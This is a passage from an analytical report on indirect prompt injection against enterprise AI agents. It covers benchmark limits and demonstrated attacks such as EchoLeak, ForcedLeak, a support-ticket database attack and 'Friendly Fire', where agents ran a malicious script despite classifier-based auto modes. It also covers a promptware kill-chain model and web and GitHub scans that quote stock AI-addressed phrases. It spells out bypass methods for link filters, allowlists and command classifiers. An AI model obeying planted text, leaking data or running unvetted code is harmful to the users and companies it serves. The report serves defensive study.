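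Cisco's figure of 92 per cent comes from live attacks of a different kind. For *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested eight open-weight models in conversations of several turns. Its testers rephrased a refused request or approached it gradually. The attacks succeeded in about 92 per cent of conversations with the most vulnerable model and about 26 per cent with the least vulnerable.

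In Cisco's test, the attacker types to the model directly and succeeds when the model produces something its maker forbids. In an indirect injection, the attacker usually gets only one piece of text in front of the agent, such as a sentence planted in an invoice, and sees no reply, so can't steer a conversation. Cisco's result is therefore relevant to a company that offers the public a chatbot built on one of these models, but it doesn't measure how often indirect injections succeed.

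### From a test result to a company's exposure

A company's exposure depends on how many hostile texts reach its agent, how often they work, and what happens when they do. Laboratory tests measure only the second. If 20 doctored invoices reached Marlow in a year and each had a 0.5 per cent chance of working, the company could expect one wrong payment in ten years. With 2,000 invoices, it could expect ten a year. A benchmark cannot show which number of invoices is closer to the truth, because the testers supply all the attacks.

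Even the 0.5 per cent rate is uncertain for any particular company. Test attackers often know the agent's task and can retry without risk, while a stranger writing to Marlow has to guess which tools the agent has, and a failed attempt may alert somebody. For similar reasons, Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their rates as measures of security in real deployments.

Tests can also understate how often agents can be steered. In their contest, the attacker controlled one piece of text and had one exchange, whereas a criminal could plant a false note in an agent's memory and use it two months later. Testers also miss methods they haven't thought of. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent recorded no successful attacks in 72 scenarios, but an independent researcher later succeeded in roughly 60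 to 80 per cent of a small number of attempts.

Marlow could reduce the uncertainty by attacking a copy of its own agent that has the same tools, supplier records and payment rules. The test would show whether the thirty-day hold on changed bank details stops the transfer after the model accepts the false note. Marlow would still need data from outside the test to learn how many people are sending such notes.

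## Demonstrated attacks on enterprise products

Security researchers also attack finished products, usually from their own accounts or machines. These products include the filters, permissions and display software that customers get. Some of the attacks below depended on faults in that software as well as on a model that followed the wrong text. An imitation mailbox would not have contained those faults.

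### EchoLeak: stealing files by email

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the emails and files the employee has permission to open and puts relevant passages in the model's context window. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, built an attack that used this search to steal data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack step by step, based on Aim Labs' publications.

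The attacker only had to send an employee an email. It read like ordinary office correspondence, asking the recipient to compile confidential project material for compliance reasons, and contained no malware. The attack took effect only when the employee asked Copilot a question to which the email seemed relevant. Copilot then retrieved the email along with the company's own documents, followed the attacker's instructions, and put the most sensitive details in a web address inside its answer. The attacker didn't need a login because Copilot used the employee's right to read those documents.

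Microsoft had anticipated much of this. A classifier screened incoming text for injected commands, but it missed the email because the attacker had addressed it to the human reader and avoided the usual wording of an injection. Copilot also deleted links to outside sites from its answers, because a web address can carry stolen data. But the filter recognised only the most common way of writing links in Markdown, a notation for formatting text. It missed links that put a label in the sentence and the address at the end of the document.

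At this stage the employee would still have had to click the link. The attacker removed that step by having Copilot produce an image, which the program displaying the answer loaded automatically. The program loaded images only from approved sites. The attacker's server was not one of them, but a Microsoft Teams service that creates previews was, and it would fetch any address it received. The request therefore went to Teams, which passed it on to the attacker with the stolen data in the address. The employee would have seen at most a broken image. The attacker had also instructed Copilot not to mention the email, so the answer gave no hint that the email had influenced it.

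Aim Labs reported the flaw privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June, saying that customers did not need to take any action and that it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft now removes the less common type of link and embedded images from outside material. It has also reportedly added options to stop outside messages from reaching Copilot in some contexts.

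Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection causing data theft in a production AI system, and they describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. But *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists an earlier attack on the same product, from August 2024, in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger used a malicious email to extract login codes. The phrase "real-world" in the title of Reddy and Gujral's paper refers only to the product, as there is no known theft through EchoLeak outside Aim Labs' own tests.

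### ForcedLeak: a web form and a $5 domain

Companies that use Salesforce to manage their sales can put an enquiry form on their website. Each submission becomes a record in the customer database, where Salesforce's agent product, Agentforce, may read it later. In 2025 the security company Noma Security showed that an outsider could write instructions into such a form. When a query brought up the record, the agent followed the instructions and used its access to customer records to collect data for the attacker.

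Agentforce could send data only to approved web domains, but the registration of one approved domain had expired. Brodt and colleagues report that an attacker could buy the domain for $5, and the data would then go to the attacker's server because Agentforce still treated the domain as trustworthy.

EchoLeak got past a list of approved sites in a similar way. Both lists checked only the destination's name, not who would ultimately receive the data. In EchoLeak an approved service forwarded the request, and in ForcedLeak anyone could buy the approved domain name.

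### A support ticket that reaches the database

An attacker may not need an outside server. Park's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, published by the security company Trend Micro, describes a company that connects an agent to its database to sort support tickets. Anyone who can file a ticket can write to this agent. The attacker files a ticket containing instructions in plain language, and the firewall lets it through because it contains no code.

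The agent reads the ticket during its routine work. It then uses its own service account to collect authentication tokens, which are credentials that systems accept in place of a password, and posts them in a public comment thread. Nobody has to click anything, and the activity appears in the log as an authorised agent using its authorised tools. In another version, the agent encrypts every email address in the customer table with a key that only the attacker has. It uses the database's own encryption functions, so no malicious program runs on the company's machines.

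Park argues that ordinary database permissions don't help, because they control which tables an agent can use but not which rows. This is only partly convincing. An agent that sorts tickets has no obvious need to read a table of authentication tokens, and an account without access to that table could not have leaked the tokens. The argument is stronger for the customer table, which a support agent probably needs.

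The database attack also involved an older software flaw. Many developers connect agents to the database program PostgreSQL through an MCP server, and Park examined one that was supposed to allow only read access. A way around that restriction had been public for more than a year, but the version on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software, still contained the flaw. Few outsiders could have exploited it before because they had no way to send commands to the database, but an agent that issues whatever commands a ticket describes makes this possible. Trend Micro reported the flaw in January 2026, and the software disappeared from Docker Hub shortly afterwards. Its removal did not fix the copies that people had already downloaded.

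According to Park, the software had more than 100,000 downloads, and users had connected it to agents in "countless production deployments". The download count doesn't establish wide production use, because one company's automated build system may download the same package hundreds of times, and many developers download software only to try it. Trend Micro sells protection against these attacks, and the article's subtitle, "Your AI Agent Is Already Compromised", goes well beyond its evidence.

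Park's third example is an agent that extracts details from passports for identity checks. Hidden text in a passport image makes the agent reveal other customers' records. Park tested the attack on 13 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and it fully or partly succeeded against nearly every vendor.

### Friendly Fire: attacking an agent during a security review

In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy, demonstrated an attack on agents that were checking code for security problems. Most companies build software partly from open-source libraries written by strangers, and an attacker who compromises a library can reach everyone who uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI promote their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, as a way to examine such code. The agent therefore has to read untrusted material, often while it can run commands on the company's machine.

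In AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf describe modifying a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates. They added a script that appeared to run well-known code-checking tools but also launched a hidden malicious program. They put harmless source code with a matching name next to the program and copied some of its text into the program, so that an agent comparing the two would conclude that they belonged together. Finally, they added a short paragraph to the library's README, the introductory file that almost every project has. The paragraph recommended the script as a routine check before submitting changes.

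The user then asked the agent to perform security testing on the folder. The agent read the README, inspected the script, compared the program with its supposed source code and judged both safe. It ran the script, and the attacker's program ran on the user's machine. The README gave advice of a kind that human developers follow every day and contained no command to the agent. Claude Code had detected and stopped a cruder attack, in which the maintainer of a testing tool called jqwik planted an instruction to delete tests and code.

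Both agents were in a mode that lets them work without constant supervision, called auto mode in Claude Code and auto-review in Codex. In these modes, a classifier checks the agent's commands before they run and prompts the user only about those it classifies as risky. In the demonstration, the classifier let the script run without warning the user.

Milanov and Khlaaf designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Opus 4.8 identified that the program did not match the source code, but the agent ran it anyway. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether geopy contained any prompt injections, neither model found them.

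AI Now gives no success rate, but Milanov and Khlaaf write that they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", and that it may not always produce the same result. They stopped once the program was running and did not try to gain further privileges or reach other machines. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reported no known use of the method by criminals and noted that users had to switch on the autonomous modes themselves. That requirement soon became less important for Claude Code, because Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its plans from 14 August.

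### The dispute over a remedy

AI Now Institute claims that the problem can't be solved with the current design of language models because the models can't reliably separate instructions from data. It also claims that the usual mitigations will fail against this attack. In its view, a classifier can't make up for the models' weakness because an attacker can write the same malicious program in endless ways. Requiring a person to approve each command removes the benefit of automation, and people who see many requests stop reading them carefully.

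Milanov and Khlaaf are also pessimistic about sandboxes as a defense. A sandbox confines the agent to an isolated part of the machine, but they say sandboxes have flaws too, and they cite two that other people found in Claude Code's own sandbox. Their experiment showed that the models and classifiers failed, but it gives less support to their view of sandboxes. According to The Hacker News, the agent ran without a sandbox in the tested setup, and the researchers did not try to escape from one.

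AI Now recommends against letting an agent read untrusted material if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. It also advises against basing security decisions on such an agent's output. That would rule out most reviews of outside code by agents.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI rejects this conclusion, though he agrees that better training won't remove the weakness. He blames the damage on giving one process untrusted data, the power to run commands and access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier for protection. He recommends separating the three. A company could, for example, let the agent examine a library on a disposable machine that holds no passwords or customer data. An attacker who took over that machine would still have to break out of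 it to reach anything valuable.

Roey Eliyahu, head of the security company Salt Security, agreed with AI Now about the cause. In ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* [you], he argued that an attack that works unchanged on four models from two vendors reveals a structural property rather than a bug. Milanov and Khlaaf had informed Anthropic and OpenAI, although the attack falls outside the scope of the companies' programmes for reporting security flaws. Neither company had responded to ITPro before publication.

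Anthropic's closest thing to an answer was the evidence it published in August for making auto mode the default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes the results. Anthropic observed 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89 per cent of these commands. Anthropic and AI Now agree that human approval is a poor safeguard, but Anthropic concludes that a classifier should take over, and AI Now that the agent shouldn't have such powers at all.

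For disguised attacks, as opposed to clearly dangerous commands, Anthropic relied on the commissioned test run by Trajectory Labs, in which no attack succeeded. The models tested included Sonnet 5, which had run the malicious program for AI Now earlier in July. Anthropic may have changed Claude Code in the meantime, or the test's 72 scenarios may not have included an attack like Friendly Fire.

Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He imagined a package whose testing instructions tell developers to download a second, malicious package first, and he couldn't see how any version of auto mode would protect against it. Later that month, Rehberger got past auto mode on Claude Opus 5 with the attack that worked in 60 to 80 per cent of attempts. Willison explains in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that Rehberger had the agent unpack an archive and run code that quietly loaded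 a planted file from it. Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that those rates come from only five runs of each version. Five runs are too few to estimate the rate reliably, but they show that it isn't zero.

### Decisions, clicks and ordinary flaws

The four main cases differ in what the attacker could write to and in how much the attack owed to faults outside the model.

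| Case | Where the attacker writes | What the agent does | What the user does | Ordinary software weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An email | Puts confidential data in an image address | Asks Copilot a question | Incomplete link filter, and a Teams service that fetches any address |
| ForcedLeak | A website enquiry form | Sends out customer records | Makes a query that retrieves the record | Expired domain on the approved list |
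| Trend Micro's database attack | A support ticket | Exposes or alters database records | Nothing | Known way around read-only access |
| Friendly Fire | A library's files | Runs the attacker's program | Asks for a security review | None |

In all four cases the attacker got the AI system to take an action. In Friendly Fire, the agent and the classifier both first had to misjudge the program as safe. None of the attackers wanted to change a ranking or win an approval for its own sake. In Park's passport example the attacker wanted to steal other customers' records, although a fraudster might have more use for an agent that accepted a false passport. Data theft is also the most common result in the wider collection by Brodt and colleagues. These demonstrations are therefore more informative for a company that gives an agent tools than for one that uses an AI reviewer to screen suppliers.

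Researchers call EchoLeak a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to open a link or an attachment. The employee only has to use Copilot for normal work. Other attacks work only if the user makes a mistake. Reprompt, which the security company Varonis demonstrated against Microsoft Copilot in January 2026, began when the user clicked a link whose address contained the injected text. In TrustFall, from the security company Adversa, a developer had to confirm that a folder was trustworthy. Training employees to be suspicious may help against these two attacks, but it would do little against the four in the table, where everyone was doing their normal work.

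Vendors can properly repair the ordinary flaws in EchoLeak and ForcedLeak. Microsoft could correct its link filter, and a vendor can remove an expired domain from a list. Such repairs stop the data from leaving even if the model still follows the attacker's text. Friendly Fire has no comparable flaw to repair, so AI Now recommends changing how companies use the agents.

### The promptware kill chain

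Brodt and colleagues, who include the security writer Bruce Schneier, argue that attacks like these have become a form of malware, which they call promptware. They divide a promptware attack into seven stages, adapting the "kill chain" model of conventional intrusions that the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011. Defenders who fail to keep an attack out can still try to stop it at a later stage.

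| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context window | A poisoned email, web page or calendar invitation |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past a restriction from its training or instructions | Role-play, or a claim that earlier instructions no longer apply |
| Reconnaissance | The model, following the text, works out which data and tools it can reach | A 2024 demonstration on an AI application |
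| Persistence | The text survives to affect later work | A false entry in ChatGPT's memory |
| Command and control | The system repeatedly fetches new instructions from the attacker | ChatGPT checking a page on GitHub for orders |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or programs | Morris II, a worm that copied itself into outgoing emails |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | Theft, a payment or the running of a program |

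Reconnaissance comes later in these attacks than in a conventional intrusion, where attackers study the target before they enter. An attacker who plants text on a public web page may not know which company's agent will read it, so the text can direct the model to find out what is available. Most attackers skip reconnaissance because they write the payload for one product.

Brodt and colleagues applied the scheme to 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three cases from 2023 had more than three stages. Seven of the 12 cases from 2024 had four or more, as did 15 of the 21 cases from 2025 and January 2026. In total, 22 of the 36 cases had four or more stages, although the paper's abstract gives at least 21. No case had more than five. Only ChatGPT's GitHub example and Reprompt had command and control through the model itself.

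The paper calls these cases incidents, and some of them campaigns, and does not count demonstrations separately. According to its references, all 21 of the recent cases come from work by academics, independent researchers or security companies, including six from Rehberger, and none comes from a criminal investigation. The growing number of stages therefore shows that researchers have learned to build longer attacks, on products that offer more to attack, but it is not evidence that criminals have done the same.

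The threshold of four stages is also fairly easy to reach. Every case has an entry stage and a result stage, and 20 of the 21 recent ones are also listed under privilege escalation, so one more stage is usually enough. Brodt and colleagues count an email as persistent if it stays in a mailbox where a later search may retrieve it. This rule gives four stages to EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and GeminiJack, an attack on Google's enterprise assistant through shared documents and invitations. Without it, those three cases would have three stages, and 12 of the 21 would still reach four. EchoLeak's privilege escalation is also debatable, since the table records only that Copilot automatically mixed outside mail with internal documents. Brodt and colleagues caution that the stages overlap and that the scheme is not a rigid classification.

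The scheme is more useful for finding gaps in defences. Brodt and colleagues reviewed published countermeasures and found that most work had gone into preventing initial access and privilege escalation. They found three countermeasures each for command and control and for lateral movement, and none for reconnaissance. A company trying to contain successful injections therefore has less research to draw on.

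### Straiker's figures for successful attacks

Straiker, which sells security for AI agents, reports more successful exploits than any other source here. It ran thousands of attack scenarios against coding agents, office assistants and agents that companies build for themselves, and more than 1,700 succeeded, according to the trade publication SecurityInfoWatch. Of the successful attacks on coding agents, 36 per cent ran code on the developer's machine. Of those on office assistants such as ChatGPT Enterprise and Microsoft 365 Copilot, 91 per cent extracted data without alerting the user.

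Both percentages are shares of successful attacks, so neither is an attack success rate. Suppose Straiker had made 1,000 attempts on coding agents. If 100 had succeeded, the 36 per cent that led to running code would be 3.6 per cent of all attempts. If 500 had succeeded, the same share would be 18 per cent of all attempts. The published summary doesn't give the number of attempts for each type of agent, so a buyer can't tell which rate is closer to the real one. Successful attacks on coding agents seem to give the attacker control of a machine about a third of the time, while most successful attacks on office assistants seem to cause a quiet leak.

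Even this depends on which attacks Straiker chose to run. If its researchers mostly tried to extract data from office assistants, most of their successes would be leaks. Straiker also says its researchers bought Google advertisements in an experiment to rank above a legitimate installation page and collect credentials for coding agents. That method deceives a developer looking for software and doesn't involve a decision by the agent.

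### What a demonstration proves and leaves unknown

One successful run is enough to prove that text written by an outsider could cause a result the vendor meant to prevent, though only for the version and settings tested. Before Aim Labs' work, Microsoft could reasonably have thought that the link filter and the list of approved sites would contain a mistake by the model. Aim Labs showed that a single email could defeat both.

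It is harder to tell how often the attack would work for someone else, because researchers can adjust an email or a README until it succeeds, and they seldom publish the versions that failed. The demonstrations also don't show how many customers had a vulnerable configuration. Friendly Fire required a user to give a compromised library to an agent in an autonomous mode, and nobody has counted how often that happens.

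It is also uncertain whether criminals used these flaws before they were repaired. The usual statement that there is no evidence of exploitation is more convincing when someone had records to search. Microsoft at least had them for EchoLeak, because it runs Copilot on its own servers and the stolen data would have passed through its Teams service. No one has similar records for the PostgreSQL software from Docker Hub, which customers run on their own machines. If an attacker had used a support ticket against one of these customers, the only trace might be a log of what looked like routine work by an authorised agent.

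## Scans of the web and network data for planted instructions

Researchers have also searched for payloads that other people planted. Most have searched the public web because anyone can download an archive of it, whereas outsiders can't access a company's mailbox and files. These scans can find attempted attacks but can't confirm their effects. In a typical scan, a program searches for telltale phrases, a second filter removes pages that only discuss prompt injection, and people read the rest.

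### Searches of a public web archive

Common Crawl is a public archive that adds a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages every month. In April 2026 Google, which makes the Gemini assistant and sells security services, reported on a search of several snapshots. Its analysts looked for phrases such as "if you are an AI". They then used Gemini to classify the intent of each suspicious passage and check whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results.

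Most of the planted instructions were harmless or self-interested. Some site owners jokingly told AI systems to change their tone, or asked them to add context to a summary. Others wanted assistants to recommend their business over competitors, or AI systems to stay away. One site tried to lure AI systems to a page that streams endless text, presumably to waste their resources.

Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete the files on a user's machine. It considered these crude and attributed most of what it found to individuals running experiments or pranks. It saw no significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

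Google reports that malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gives no absolute counts, so the rise is hard to interpret. An increase from 25 cases to 33 could easily be chance, unlike one from 2,500 to 3,300. Snapshots also differ in size, and Google does not say whether it corrected for this. A snapshot of 2.64 billion pages would contain about 32 per cent more cases than one of 2 billion even if the share of malicious pages had not changed.

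*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) does give absolute counts. The academic team searched for 3,963 phrases in about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They grouped similar matches together and checked them by hand, confirming 12,075 payloads on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The pages came from 285 hosts, or about one host in 87,000.

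The site's own operator had planted the payload in 81 per cent of cases. Most of the others were in material that outsiders had posted, such as job advertisements. About two-thirds of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained a payload then, which suggests that many of these texts are long-standing and not part of a new campaign.

To study what the payloads were for, the team added 3,312 more from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. The table shows the purposes of all 15,387 payloads. Its counts add up to more than that because one payload can have several purposes.

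| Purpose | Payloads |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Replace the system's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Extract data | 13 |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but the most common wording, found in 3,504 payloads, tells the system to return random numbers and may only be meant to deter crawlers. The payloads that would worry a company most are rare. Only 48 promoted a job candidate, and 13 were meant to extract data, nine of them the system's own instructions.

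IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* describes a later search of Common Crawl by Signals Corps, which publishes security research. Signals Corps examined the HTTP headers in 217 million server responses from a 2026 snapshot. These headers are technical fields that a server sends with a page and that a browser does not display. Nearly 8,000 sites had headers addressed to AI systems. That is many more than the 285 hosts in the earlier study, but the difference does not establish growth, because Signals Corps counted any header addressed to AI, while Khodayari and colleagues counted only text that contained a known injection phrase and passed their review.

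One of the headers contained an instruction for agents to run a command, supposedly as part of a security check. The header came from AgentPwn, a research project that runs a honeypot (a site meant to attract agents so that researchers can study them). The command downloaded a legitimate security scanner. A scan can therefore pick up a researcher's experiment that looks exactly like an attack.

### Why innocent pages outnumber the dangerous ones

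Small errors add up in a search of billions of pages. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one innocent page in 100,000. In a snapshot of 2 billion pages, the number of innocent pages it flags is about

2,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 20,000

A person who read one page a minute would need 333 hours to check them, or about eight working weeks.

This error rate is realistic. The phrase search by Khodayari and colleagues flagged 20,350 pages in Common Crawl, and their review confirmed 9,676. Across 1.2 billion addresses, the other 10,674 pages amount to about 0.9 errors per 100,000.

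How much false alarms matter depends on how many pages contain a payload. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found, about 16,000 of 2 billion pages would have a payload of some kind. If a detector flagged all of them and 20,000 pages without one, about 45 per cent of the flagged pages would be real cases, and people could review the flagged pages to remove the false alarms.

A flagged page is much less likely to be a true positive when the scan looks only for data theft. Khodayari and colleagues found ten pages with data-theft payloads across all their sources. Even if all ten had come from Common Crawl, 2 billion pages would contain only about 17. With the same error rate, about one flagged page in 1,200 would contain such a payload. A second filter that removed 99 per cent of the false positives would still leave 200 of them alongside the 17.

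The errors also tend to involve pages where security specialists quote payloads to warn about them. Google found that most matches in a simple search were harmless, and many came from research papers, security articles and teaching material. A phrase detector could easily flag Unit 42's article on planted instructions, which opens with a directive to AI agents not to follow the examples below.

The problem is worse on GitHub, where developers often discuss such attacks. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched a month of GitHub posts for 3,721 phrases. After they removed text from AI review tools and repository owners, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false positives. About 53 were ordinary English that happened to match, such as "new instructions", and 29 were vulnerability reports or security discussions.

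### What security companies report from their own data

Security companies can also search their telemetry, the data their products collect while protecting customers. The telemetry may include pages an archive misses, but outsiders cannot repeat the search. The companies tend to publish striking cases without giving the total number they found.

Unit 42's March 2026 report describes 12 cases and 22 techniques for hiding or wording a payload, including zero-size text, text in several languages and commands split across several parts of a page. It illustrates many of the techniques with a single page, a scam advertisement aimed at an AI reviewer, which contained 24 injection attempts. Whoever wrote the page had labelled some of the methods in its code. The count of 22 therefore partly reflects how many techniques one determined author can assemble, as well as which techniques are common.

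Most payloads in the telemetry were simpler. About 76 per cent of the pages contained only one payload, and plain visible text was the most common delivery method, at 37.8 per cent. Unit 42 classed 85.2 per cent of jailbreak methods, its term for ways of wording a payload to get past a model's safeguards, as social engineering. Here, social engineering means giving the model a false reason to obey, for example by presenting the command as a security update or a message from an administrator.

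The most common intents were irrelevant output (28.6 per cent), data destruction (14.2 per cent) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5 per cent). Unit 42 does not give the total number of payloads, so the sample could be large or very small. Six, three and two payloads out of 21, for example, would produce almost the same percentages.

Its figures for jailbreak methods do allow a rough minimum estimate. Two methods have shares of 2.1 and 1.8 per cent. Because the counts behind them are whole numbers, two different shares can be this close only if the total is above 250. But a page can use several methods, so the number of pages could be smaller.

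The share for data destruction also sounds more alarming than the examples are. Unit 42 grades severity by intent, not effect, so it gives its highest grade, critical, to a one-line hidden comment telling the reader to delete its database. The scam advertisement, with 24 attempts and a product to sell, gets only the second-highest grade. A company deciding what to defend against first would probably reverse that order, since few agents that browse the web can delete a database.

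In April 2026, Forcepoint, which sells web and data security, published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Sewani says the company's telemetry flagged pages containing any of four stock phrases, such as "If you are an LLM". The ten payloads include an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal, a command to delete files and a request for donations. Sewani concludes that such attacks are "actively weaponized across the open web".

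Several of the ten support a milder reading. One hidden text says that the copyright owner forbids the AI system to answer questions about the page, and includes a request for a poem about corn instead. Another is an instruction to credit the site's author in any summary and to add the word "cows" repeatedly. A third is a request for a secret key, but it also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking exercise, so the page may be a puzzle. Google would probably have classified the first two as pranks or attempts to control a summary.

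Sewani also infers from similar wording on different sites that the people who wrote the instructions share organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues similarly report that 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of the payloads they found. However, people copying a well-known joke from one another would produce the same pattern, and the most common template was the request for random numbers.

The evidence of criminal intent is stronger in Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026. Zscaler, which sells cloud security, found a site that posed as the documentation for a Python library. Its operator filled the page with search terms so that an agent looking for help with the library would find it. In hidden text, the operator told the agent that it needed a $3 licence to fix an error and directed it to pay by card or in the cryptocurrency Ethereum.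 The page displayed a fake key after a cryptocurrency payment. The operator also repeated the offer in the page's structured data, a machine-readable description meant for search engines, which some agents may trust more than ordinary text.

Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar site. It also found a second operation that imitated the cryptocurrency service DeBank and used hidden text to instruct AI systems to rank the fake site first. This resembles ordinary search fraud, but it targets an assistant's recommendations instead of search results.

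### Pages that appear in more than one report

These reports are not fully independent. The payload with the $5,000 request was on perceptivepumpkin.com, which both Unit 42 and Sewani list. Unit 42 and Zscaler both list runners-daily-blog.com, which had instructions meant to make agents buy running shoes. Unit 42 presented it as a separate case in March, and Zscaler connected it in July to the GitHub account behind the false licence fee.

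Two other links are less certain. Sewani describes hidden text on kassoon.com that directs the AI system's users to the site and ends with an order to stop. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,262 copies of a template with the same message and ending, all on a single unnamed host that is probably kassoon.com. Two other sites, storage3d.com (reported by Unit 42) and archibase.co (reported by Sewani), both put a request for donations in the page's metadata, with a link to the payment company Stripe. They may have the same author, but neither company has confirmed it.

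| Site | Reports | Link |
|---|---|---|
| perceptivepumpkin.com | Unit 42 and Sewani | Same address in both |
| runners-daily-blog.com | Unit 42 and Zscaler | Same address in both |
| kassoon.com | Sewani and probably Khodayari and colleagues | Same message and ending |
| storage3d.com and archibase.co | Unit 42 and Sewani | Similar method only |

Unit 42 lists 16 addresses, Forcepoint 10 and Zscaler 11, which leaves 35 without the two duplicates. Ten of these are linked to the same GitHub account, two appear in Unit 42's case about the $5,000 payment, and two belong to the scam advertisement. If each of these groups and each remaining address counts as one operator, the three lists cover about 24 operators. The published examples come from a small group of sites, although three reports within five months can give the impression of a fast-growing wave of attacks.

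### Companies that plant recommendations

Microsoft (2026), which sells email security and the Copilot assistant, published a study in February of links to AI assistants in email traffic. Over 60 days, its researchers found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies that tried to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory.

The method uses web addresses that open an assistant with a message already filled in, a feature most assistants offer. Companies placed such links behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". The message asked for a summary of the page and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. An employee of Marlow Pumps might click such a button on a foundry's blog in March, then in June ask the assistant for a shortlist of foundries. If the assistant had stored the instruction, that foundry would have an advantage the employee didn't know about.

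The model receives the filled-in message as the employee's own request, although somebody else wrote it. The attack therefore falls between direct and indirect prompt injection, and training a model to distrust text from outside sources would do little to stop it. A company could more easily search for the links, and Microsoft published queries for this.

Microsoft says that every case involved a legitimate business rather than a threat actor. The companies worked in fields such as finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products. Freely available marketing tools generate the buttons, which helps explain why similar wording appeared in so many industries.

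The study comes closer than the web scans to a decision that a company might delegate, such as choosing a supplier. But Microsoft counted prompts and does not report how many people clicked on them or how many assistants stored the instruction. It says only that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviours no longer occurred when its researchers tried to reproduce them. Its examples of ruined investments and unsafe advice to parents are hypothetical.

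### Hidden text on GitHub and in agents' tools

Nakibly and Babo work for Radware, which sells network and application security, and Nakibly also works for the Technion, a university in Israel. After their phrase search produced so many false positives, they looked for hidden text regardless of its wording. GitHub lets authors include comments that do not appear on the page but remain in the raw text, which most agents receive.

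The researchers searched 142.7 million issues, proposed code changes and comments from August 2025 to September 2026, and 4.9 million of these contained hidden text. Two language models, one fast and one stronger, classified the hidden text. A program then removed text that came from a project's own forms. Without this step, the researchers would have attributed 60 per cent of the findings to the wrong person, typically someone who had only filled in a form that already contained the hidden text. They read everything that remained.

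The search produced 2,281 findings, of which 43 were attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million items. Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack if it tries to make another party's agent act against that party's interests. About two-thirds of the findings were notes that projects use to coordinate their own agents. Another 374 told AI reviewers what language, tone or format to use, and 345 restricted agents or tried to expose them.

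In July 2026, for example, somebody filed an ordinary-looking bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project and used a hidden comment to give instructions to the project's agent for finding duplicate reports. The agent was to copy an access token to a place where a later step might reveal it, in a form that would get past GitHub's automatic masking of secrets.

Attacks on GitHub appear to be more carefully targeted than those on the open web. More than half were aimed at the agents that maintainers use to sort reports, review code or run automated tests. One in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied the project's setup. These agents often hold access tokens, which gives attackers a reason to make the effort.

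The rate of findings more than doubled in four months, from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new issues and proposed changes. This increase does not measure growth in attacks, because coordination notes, the largest group, grew fivefold over the period. Nakibly and Babo compare their overall rate of 16 per million with about 13 per million pages on the open web. The web figure seems to include the payloads from Censys and Shodan. Common Crawl alone gives about ten payloads per million addresses.

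Tool descriptions and other instructions for agents are a newer subject of study. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that Ox Security, a security vendor, analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions appeared in 22 per cent of the MCP servers that Ox had flagged as suspicious, and in 26 per cent of the flagged agent skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent can load for a task. The article does not give the number of flagged components, so these figures cannot be used to estimate the share of all MCP servers or agent skills that are affected.

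### Channels that the scans miss

The scans cover the channels that outsiders can observe, but attackers may choose others. The table compares the main channels into a company's AI systems with what these researchers searched.

| Channel | Who searched it | What the search missed |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Google, Khodayari and colleagues and the security companies | Pages behind a login, most social media, and text that a site shows only to AI agents |
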